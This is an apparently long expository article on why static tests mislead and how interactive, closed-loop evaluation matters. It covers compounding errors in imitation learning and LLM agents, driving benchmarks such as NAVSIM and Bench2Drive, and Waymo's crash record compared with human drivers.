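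Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, propose a general format for testing models through interaction. At each step, the model chooses an action based on the history, *a*_t ~ π(· | *h*_t), and the environment returns the next observation. So they too define the tested system as a mapping from histories to actions, with probabilities. They then distinguish two settings. In "interactive games", the model tries to collect as much reward as possible against other players. In "interactive proofs", it has to find a hidden answer *y*\* within a budget *B*:

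maximise the probability that ŷ = *y*\*, with total cost of actions ≤ *B*

Here ŷ is the model's final answer. The score is therefore the share of final answers that are correct, as in a static test, but the model has to request some of its input.

The name "interactive proofs" is misleading for Yue and colleagues' tests, because the model questions an all-knowing judge that it can trust, and nobody has to prove anything. In complexity theory, an interactive proof involves a weak verifier questioning a powerful prover who may be lying. The tests are closer to Twenty Questions, so we can't use the theorem IP = PSPACE to interpret their scores.

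One of the tests consists of 46 puzzles, each a short story that seems paradoxical but has a hidden explanation. The model has 20 rounds to ask yes-or-no questions or submit an explanation. Six models, all small or older ones such as GPT-5-mini, scored 0% when they had to answer without asking questions. With 20 rounds, the best of them, Gemini-3-flash, solved 30.4%. The models scored 0% mostly because Yue and colleagues chose stories that don't contain enough information to solve the puzzles. Still, the result clearly shows that a static version of these puzzles would measure almost nothing.

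Yue and colleagues' mathematics test is harder to interpret. The models worked on 52 difficult problems and could ask a judge, which had the full solution, whether a step was correct. Grok-4.1-fast solved 76.9% this way. Repeated independent attempts, in which the model generated roughly the same amount of text, scored roughly 20% to 50% lower. They conclude that repeated attempts can underestimate what a model can do.

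But the judge also gave the models information about the solution. It could reply to a question about a step in four ways ("yes", "no", "both" and "irrelevant"), so each reply carried up to two bits, and 20 replies could carry up to 40. The independent attempts received no such information, and for Grok-4.1-fast the matched budget allowed only one attempt. The higher scores therefore reflect both the model's skill at asking questions and the judge's knowledge of the answers, much as the chess player's results reflect the masters' skill.

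The environment had an even larger effect in a test where models had to reconstruct a web page from a vague description, with 20 chances to ask about it. Asking questions raised Grok-4.1-fast's score from 53.19 to 57.12. When Yue and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the description, answered the questions and graded the result, Grok-4.1-fast's score fell from 57.22 to 31.28. The ranking of the tested models stayed broadly stable, so the test may still be useful for comparing them, but their scores depend heavily on which model fills those three roles.

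## How small errors add up when each action changes the next input

Suppose a robot needs 100 steps to clean a room, gets each step right 99% of the time, and has to get all of them right. If the steps are independent, so that an error at one step makes errors at other steps neither more nor less likely, its chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

This robot would score 99% on a static test of single steps, but it would fail to clean the room in almost two out of three attempts.

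Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around and ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*. With accuracy *p* per step, the answer is about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives:

| Accuracy per step | Longest task, in steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
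| 99.9% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 |

On a static test with 1,000 questions, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% means only nine more correct answers, so the model appears to be near its ceiling. In a long task, the same improvement at each step lets the model work ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects an error. A cleaning robot could violate both assumptions. If it drops a cup, its accuracy may fall because it now has to deal with broken china, which may be harder than anything it has practised. It can also correct some errors, for example by picking up a sock it has dropped.

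### When an error leads somewhere unfamiliar

In *imitation learning*, a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. Suppose it chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and the task has *T* steps. If errors didn't affect later states, the program would make about ε*T* errors on average. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the number can instead be of the order of ε*T*², because a single error can take the program into states that the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow.

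*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the program is completely lost after its first error. The chance that this error comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), since the program has to be right *t* − 1 times and then wrong once. Every step from then on is bad, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 bad steps. Adding up all the possibilities gives

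expected bad steps = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1) × (*T* − *t* + 1), for *t* from 1 to *T*

Each term is at most ε*T* and there are *T* terms, so the total is at most ε*T*². It also can't exceed *T*, the number of steps in the task.

For ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the sum is about 37 bad steps. If errors never carried over, there would be about 1. Most real tasks fall in between. If the program repairs half of its remaining deviations at each step, an error causes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 bad steps on average. The program makes about one error in 100 steps, so about 2 steps are bad.

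| Deviations repaired at each step | Bad steps in 100 | Bad steps in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2 |
| Half | 2 | 4 |
| One in ten | 8 | 17 |
| None | 37 | 114 |

All four programs would score 99% on a static test made from the expert's recordings, because they differ only in what happens after an error. Doubling the length of the task doubles the number of bad steps for a program that repairs its errors quickly, but triples it for a program that never repairs them.

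The ε*T*² bound describes the worst case. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading *T* as how long one mistake can keep causing problems, which may be much shorter than the whole task. For example, a robot that puts a book on the wrong shelf can still put the socks away correctly.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound that takes recovery into account. The extra cost is at most *u* × *T* × ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows only in proportion to *T*. If even the expert can't undo the damage, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of *T*. This bound also requires ε to be the error rate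 in the states the program itself reaches, which a test made from the expert's recordings doesn't measure.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a racing game, Super Tux Kart. They recorded an expert driving and trained a simple program to predict the steering from the screen image. Bagnell reports that the program predicted the steering almost as well on held-back examples as on its training examples, so a static test would have revealed little wrong. But when the program drove, the kart fell off the track three or four times per lap. More recordings didn't help, because the expert's laps were very similar and none showed how to get back from the edge.

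Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples from the states that the program reaches. The basic version works as follows:

1. Train the program on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the program act, and have the expert say what they would have done in each state it reaches. The program doesn't carry out these corrections.
3. Add the corrections to all the earlier examples and train the program again.
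4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about one lap of new examples, the program no longer fell off the track. DAgger also helped in a Super Mario game, where a program trained only on recordings of an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so no recording showed what to do right next to an obstacle.

DAgger helped much less when Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as an extra input. The program got 83.6% of the letters right with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the program's next input, since the image of the next letter doesn't depend on the guess.

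DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in strange situations, and the program has to make mistakes during training. Those mistakes are fine in a video game but dangerous on a public road, even though a driving program can also match recorded drives well and still control a car badly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, access to the expert during training gives no advantage over learning from recordings alone.

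DAgger also does not supply information that the program's camera misses. Bagnell describes a drone that learned to fly through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. It sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding another, because it had no memory of what it had just seen.

### Why the kind of action matters

Newer theory suggests that the risk of small errors adding up depends partly on whether a program picks its actions from a list or a continuous range. A program that chooses between "left" and "right" can match the expert exactly, while one that chooses a steering angle will almost always be slightly off.

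*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more encouraging result than the ε*T*² bound for experts who always act the same way in the same situation. With a suitable training objective, the difference between the program's runs and the expert's depends on the number of recorded runs and the range of policies the program could learn, but not directly on the length of the task. The program has more chances to go wrong in a longer task, but each recording also contains more steps to learn from.

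Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this guarantee doesn't carry over to continuous actions. They construct control problems in which small disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. A program that learns only from recordings and also acts smoothly can still make errors that grow at least in proportion to 1.05^*H*, where *H* is the number of steps, until they reach a ceiling. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

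The proof uses two systems that the program can't distinguish using the recordings alone. Each system has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems steady, but would be a poor imitation of either expert. The program therefore has to risk making corrections that suit the wrong system.

Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways to avoid the problem, such as using recordings that cover a wider range of states, or policies that commit to several actions at a time. Many robots already use the second method, called *action chunking*, and carry out a short sequence of actions before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that long enough chunks keep errors small in systems where disturbances die out.

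A robot could do better by observing less often if its policy responds badly to small deviations, because each new observation can prompt an action that makes the error worse. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this in 12 simulated tasks by adding a small error to a robot's action and checking whether the error grew or shrank. In most states, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank, and letting the policy observe again and replan rarely turned clear growth into clear shrinkage.

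These policies apparently hadn't learned to correct their own errors, but that isn't evidence that feedback is useless. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that when policies were given enough recent history, using a new observation at every step was the best or nearly the best option.

### How feedback makes a task easier

A system that can detect and retry its errors can do much better than one that must get every step right the first time. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the system gets each right 90% of the time. If it can't check its steps, it finishes without an error only 12% of the time. If it can check each step and retry once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so it completes the job 82% of the time. With two retries per step, that rises to 98%.

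This calculation assumes that the system notices every failure, that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, and that a failed attempt does no lasting damage. Programming often comes close to these conditions, because an agent can run its code, read the error message and edit the file. Writing the same program on paper, without running it, is harder even though the goal is the same.

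In *AsgardBench*, Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) tested how well models revise a plan based on what they see. The benchmark has 108 household tasks in simulated kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. In one task, the agent has to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may be clean or dirty, and empty or full, and there may be other things in the sink, so the same instruction can require different sequences of actions.

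At each turn, the model writes a plan for the rest of the task, but the simulator carries out only the first step. The model then gets a new image and feedback on whether the step succeeded, and writes its plan again. The simulator handles walking and grasping, so a failure usually comes from the model misreading the scene or planning badly.

Tupini and colleagues also ran the tasks with some of this information missing. The table gives the success rates of two models.

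| Information the model receives | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Images, and whether each step succeeded | 68.8% | 23.4% |
| Images only | 55.2% | 21.3% |
| No images, but reasons for each failure | 41.4% | 8.6% |
| No images, only whether each step succeeded | 21.9% | 4.2% |
| Neither images nor feedback | 14.2% | 0.0% |

Kimi-K2.5 succeeded almost five times as often with both images and feedback as with neither. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, scored 76.5% with images and 36.1% without them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models are about a year old, so the gaps matter more than the absolute scores.

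Some of the gap exists because a model without images doesn't know what the kitchen looked like at the start, not because it can't revise its plan. Tupini and colleagues also designed the tasks so that the right actions depend on what the agent sees. The experiment therefore shows how useful observations can be when a task needs them, but not how often everyday tasks need them.

Models also wasted many of their chances to recover. Weaker models often repeated the same action or kept attempting impossible actions until the simulator ended the run. Stronger models more often ran out of steps. A harness can help by making errors easier to undo. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent return its environment to an earlier state after an error. The system raised success rates on long tasks with several models and harnesses.

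### Language models and their own earlier errors

An agent's earlier mistakes can also affect the model directly, because they remain in the text it reads before choosing the next action. Sinha and colleagues tested this effect with a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The next word never depended on the model's answer, but all its earlier totals stayed in its input.

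All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall in accuracy means the model was adding less reliably, not just carrying old errors forward.

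To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written themselves. Even when every earlier answer was correct, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. This is probably because language models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so earlier errors make further errors more likely. Very large models handled the length of the text well but still suffered from self-conditioning.

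When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, they were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Hiding old turns from the model also helped, but this works only when the model doesn't need the information in them. Asking models to recheck their totals had mixed results, because the checks took up space in the context and sometimes introduced new errors.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one answer. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would need an accuracy of about 99.99% per word to do this. The task is very simple, though, so doing well on it doesn't show that a model could run a real project of the same length.

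*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that the same family of Qwen3 models could keep a simpler count. They only had to add 1 to a number they had written down, whereas Sinha and colleagues' task required a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn. The models' failures on the running total therefore don't mean that they lose track of every number they have to carry forward.

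Errors also cluster when agents do more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labelled each step of agents' runs as right or wrong. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard part of a task can produce several errors in a row. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause, since they inserted the errors themselves.

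An agent can take a correct step after a wrong one without repairing the damage. For example, it can edit the wrong file and then test that file correctly. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

### Do small error rates doom long tasks?

According to a well-known pessimistic argument, if each piece of text a model writes has a fixed chance of being wrong, however small, and no error can be corrected, the chance of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. Sinha and colleagues trace their simplifying assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one piece of text at a time, each based on what came before.)

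The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. If they are not independent, the share of error-free runs can be higher or lower than it predicts. In the software-engineering figures above, about one step in 21 would be wrong in the long run. If errors at that rate were independent, fewer than 1 in 100 runs of 100 steps would be error-free. With the clustering, about 5 in 100 would be, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs.

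Whether errors can be corrected matters much more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent as on track, having an uncorrected error, or failed. At each step, an agent on track has a 3% chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing failure. If the agent never corrects its errors, it has about an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing. A 50% chance of correcting an error at each step raises that to about 77%, even though an agent on track is still just as likely to make an error. These rates are illustrative and don't come from a real agent.

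Measured recovery rates can be much lower. *ReflectPO* (2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, on two agent benchmarks. The model made errors in 79% of its runs on one and 96% on the other, and later corrected only about 19% of its wrong steps. Larger models probably do better, but the chance to correct itself would give this one little protection.

On some tests, current agents also do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D scenes in which each event has to set off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones, but the drop was much smaller when it worked inside the agent harness Codex CLI. Success also falls with task length on InteractiveBench. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that finishing them depends increasingly on how the harness catches and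 repairs failures, and less on the model itself.

However, METR's warning about agents with limits above 16 hours suggests that agents can still succeed at long tasks. Suppose a job of that length takes an agent 500 actions and it succeeds half the time. If every error were fatal, the agent would need to get 99.86% of its actions right. The agents in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* made errors about 20 times as often as this would allow, even straight after a correct step. The comparison is rough because these may not be the same agents, but it suggests that long successful runs contain many errors that the agent repairs or that don't matter. The lamp-making trial directed by GPT-6.1 Sol also produced lamps despite the workers' frequent mistakes.

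The pessimistic calculation is most accurate for errors that nobody can undo. A car with a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on each trip would pass almost any test of a few hundred trips. At two trips a day, it would have an even chance of crashing within about nine and a half years.

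## Driving: matching recorded drives and controlling the car

Researchers have scored many of the same driving systems in both static and interactive tests, which gives unusually direct evidence of how the two kinds of score relate. In *open-loop evaluation*, a system receives a moment from a recorded drive and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Without carrying out the path, the tester compares it with the one driven in the recording. In *closed-loop evaluation*, a simulator carries out the system's steering and braking, shows the system the new situation, and repeats this until the car finishes its route or fails.

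### A distance in metres and a driving score

The traditional open-loop score is a distance. If *p*_t is the human driver's position at moment *t* and *p̂*_t is the position the system proposed, the average displacement error over *T* moments is

ADE = (1/*T*) × Σ |*p̂*_t − *p*_t|

Researchers still measure the distance between a system's path and the recorded one, where a lower value is better. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) measures this distance up to two seconds ahead in motorway roadworks, and also counts how often the system's path would hit an obstacle.

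Closed-loop scores depend on what happens to the car. Bench2Drive is a benchmark with 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its scoring formula, which multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that covers 90% of a route, runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 90 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 37.8. The average over all routes is the *driving score*.

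Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a cyclist 14 metres ahead is riding at 6 metres per second. In the recording, the human driver pulls out and overtakes, leaving one metre of space. System A proposes slowing gradually and staying behind the cyclist. System B proposes overtaking as the human did, but its path drifts 1.1 metres too far right and hits the cyclist. The table shows how far each path is from the recorded one.

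| Time | A: slows and waits | B: hits the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.5 m | 0 m |
| 2 seconds | 2.0 m | 0.4 m |
| 3 seconds | 4.5 m | 1.1 m |
| 4 seconds | 8.0 m | 1.1 m |
| Average | 3.75 m | 0.65 m |

By this measure, the crash is almost six times better than the safe path. Like any comparison with a single recorded solution, a distance score penalises other good choices. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. The score also treats a metre of empty road the same as a metre of road with a cyclist on it.

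### Prediction error and driving quality

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that a model's error on recorded data did not reliably predict how well it drove. Two models with the same error could drive very differently. Choosing the recordings and the error measure more carefully made the correlation between error and driving quality considerably stronger, so the problem was partly the choice of test on recorded data.

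Later results also cast doubt on open-loop scores as a measure of driving ability. Wang and colleagues recount that in a 2023 competition on nuPlan, a large collection of real drives, the system with the best open-loop score did poorly in closed-loop tests. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed that a small network could match the best open-loop scores on another collection, nuScenes, using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic. This can work because a car usually keeps moving much as it was, but such a system couldn't stop for a pedestrian.

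Some researchers have studied one part of a driving system at a time. Many systems have a *predictor*, which estimates where nearby cars and pedestrians will go, and a *planner*, which uses those predictions to choose the car's path. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran eight predictors with two planners in a simulator with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They tested each predictor in 50 scenarios per experiment and measured driving performance by combining safety, speed and smoothness.

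A predictor's average error on fixed recordings from the same simulator did not correlate significantly with driving performance. Under the more sophisticated planner, predictors with larger errors tended to drive better, though this may have been chance. Tran and colleagues then measured each predictor's error while it was guiding the car, and this error correlated much more closely with driving performance. They attribute 77% of the mismatch with the simpler planner, and 70% with the more sophisticated one, to the difference between predicting on recordings and predicting while guiding the car. When a predictor guides the car, each prediction affects how the car moves and so how other road users respond, which cannot happen in a fixed recording.

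Speed also mattered, because when the simulator ran in real time, a slow predictor left less time for planning. The best predictor in that condition assumed that everyone would keep moving at their current velocity. It took a thousandth of a second and scored 0.753, while a neural network called HiVT took 24 thousandths and scored 0.616. When the planner had 30 times as long, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.753 for HiVT and 0.761 for the simple rule. The error in metres doesn't depend on how long a prediction takes, so it doesn't measure this effect.

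In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested newer predictors in 50 nuPlan scenes that required the car to interact with others, such as merging and crossing an intersection. They used two planners. One considered only the most likely future, and the other, a *contingency planner*, prepared for several. They also included a perfect predictor, which read other road users' future movements from the recording. Some of their results are below, with driving scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

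| Predictor | Error on recordings | Driving score, simpler planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple rules of motion | 2.23–3.89 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Among the neural networks, Wayformer had the smallest prediction error, but MTR-Mini drove best with the contingency planner. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than MTR. The choice of planner made a larger difference than the choice of prediction method. Simple rules of motion did as well with the contingency planner as perfect predictions did with the simpler planner. Even with perfect predictions, the simpler planner caused collisions in 12% of the scenes.

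The ranking of the neural networks is uncertain because the 50 scenes produced few collisions. The contingency planner had four collisions using MTR and one using MTR-Mini. The other road users followed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the experiment left out the reactions that Tran and colleagues had found so important. It still shows that a few centimetres of accuracy can matter less than how the rest of the car uses the prediction, although very poor predictions worsened the contingency planner's performance.

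### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM, a benchmark released in 2024, is an attempt to make a better static test from recorded drives. The system proposes a four-second path, and a program checks what would happen if the car followed it while everyone else moved as in the recording. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply the other terms, so causing a serious collision or leaving the drivable area can reduce the whole score to zero.

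This reverses the result in the cyclist example. System B hits the cyclist, so its NC is 0, which makes its total 0. Suppose system A gets full marks for everything except progress, where it gets 0.8 because it waits. Its score is (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or about 0.92. NAVSIM still uses a recording and never lets the system act, but it doesn't require the system to imitate the human driver.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues examined whether such scores predict closed-loop driving. They collected published results for 15 systems, eight of which had complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The table gives the NAVSIM total, its collision and progress parts, and the Bench2Drive driving score, all out of 100.

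| System | NAVSIM total | Collision (NC) | Progress (EP) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

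To compare the two orderings, Wang and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

For the totals, the squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90. The two benchmarks rank only 3 of the 28 pairs of systems differently. The correlation with the driving score was 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for collisions alone.

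The older distance measure did much worse. Among seven systems with the necessary data, UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score. Smaller errors should go with better driving, so a useful error measure would have a rank correlation with driving score close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, although the scores they list give about −0.14.

### What eight systems can establish

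Eight systems are enough to suggest a real relationship between the totals, but not to measure it precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The intervals are about 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and about −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. The last two intervals overlap too much to show that progress is the better predictor.

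The low correlation for collisions also depends heavily on SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Leaving it out raises the correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67. The other seven systems all have collision scores between 97.8 and 98.6, which leaves little variation to correlate with closed-loop performance. These results therefore don't show that avoiding collisions hardly matters for good driving.

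Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive's score drops because it avoids danger so strictly that Bench2Drive penalises it for driving slowly. This is plausible in general but fits their data poorly. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt or VADv2, yet both beat it on Bench2Drive. The driving scores they compare also come, by their own account, from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive may still have got stuck in traffic, but we can't tell from the scores.

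The same system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 are only 2.3 points apart, so another run could reverse their order. The systems also differ in their sensors, network designs and training data. Several simpler formulas, including one that only adds the drivable-area and progress scores, predicted the driving order just as well as NAVSIM's, so we can't tell from eight systems which formula is best.

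Open-loop tests may be more dependable for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo who found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures as models of one family received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. A developer could therefore use recorded drives to choose between two sizes of the same model, but should be more careful when using them to compare that model with a competitor's.

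### Why NAVSIM is still proxy evidence

Guan and colleagues consider NAVSIM more informative than a distance in metres, but they still call its scores "proxy evidence", partly because nobody in the recording reacts to the car. If the car cuts in just ahead of another vehicle, that vehicle continues as it did in the original drive. A real driver might brake hard or swerve and cause a different accident.

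NAVSIM also scores only four seconds of driving at a time, which leaves little time for errors to accumulate. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that drives slightly too slowly, which lowers its NAVSIM score only a little. On a full route, the same car may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time. They suggest this may explain the remaining differences between the benchmarks, but they can't confirm it with their data.

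Closed-loop results have limits too. Bench2Drive runs in the CARLA simulator, so the streets, the camera images and the other drivers' behaviour are all artificial. Its scores also depend on the scoring rules. Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 under the version used above but 65.9 under one that multiplies the score by 0.7 for each instance of driving too slowly. Guan and colleagues recommend using at least one test based on real recordings and one in which other road users react. Good results on both would be stronger evidence than good results on one, but the correlation between the two tests can't show how often a car would crash on a real street.

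### How many miles would show that a car is safe

A developer can put cars on the road and count their crashes. But avoiding crashes is a maintenance goal, and the worst failures are rare, so the cars must drive a very long distance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated this distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

They took the American human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate, λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−λ*n*). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than this, the chance must be at most 5%:

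*n* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. The calculation also assumes nobody dies. By the same method, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

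Driving these distances before selling the cars once seemed impractical. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is very close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it doesn't establish how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. The calculation applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate for human drivers, that distance would involve only about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison.

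### The record of driverless cars

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide much stronger evidence.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
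| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes for Waymo, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would produce 8 or 9 crashes over this distance, that rate would still be about 85% below the human rate. Waymo lists 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected from human drivers. Loupia (2026) notes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the company had not previously presented its results as a number of crashes avoided. The 841 in that title is the difference in injury crashes, not in injured people.

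Waymo compiled this record itself, but from crashes it must report to the federal road-safety agency, and it publishes the data so others can check the calculation. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates. They cover passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

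The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is appropriate for asking whether replacing the average driver reduces crashes, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data for that comparison. Its adjustment for location also doesn't account for the time of day, although crashes are generally more frequent late at night. None of the cities gets much snow.

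An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found an advantage for Waymo, though on a shorter record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) compares Waymo with human drivers in four cities. The researchers read descriptions of each crash and counted those that a person would normally report to the police, finding 64 in about 50 million driverless miles (Carrier Management, 2026). From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68% (Smart Cities Dive). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026).

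The two comparisons differ more within individual cities. The Institute found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, its smallest reduction in any city except Austin, where Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one in a small sample. Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest of any city in that data. Both figures may be right, because the studies cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo's adjusted human injury rate for San Francisco is also more than three times the one for Phoenix. The apparent advantage in a city can therefore depend heavily on which crashes and which human driving are compared.

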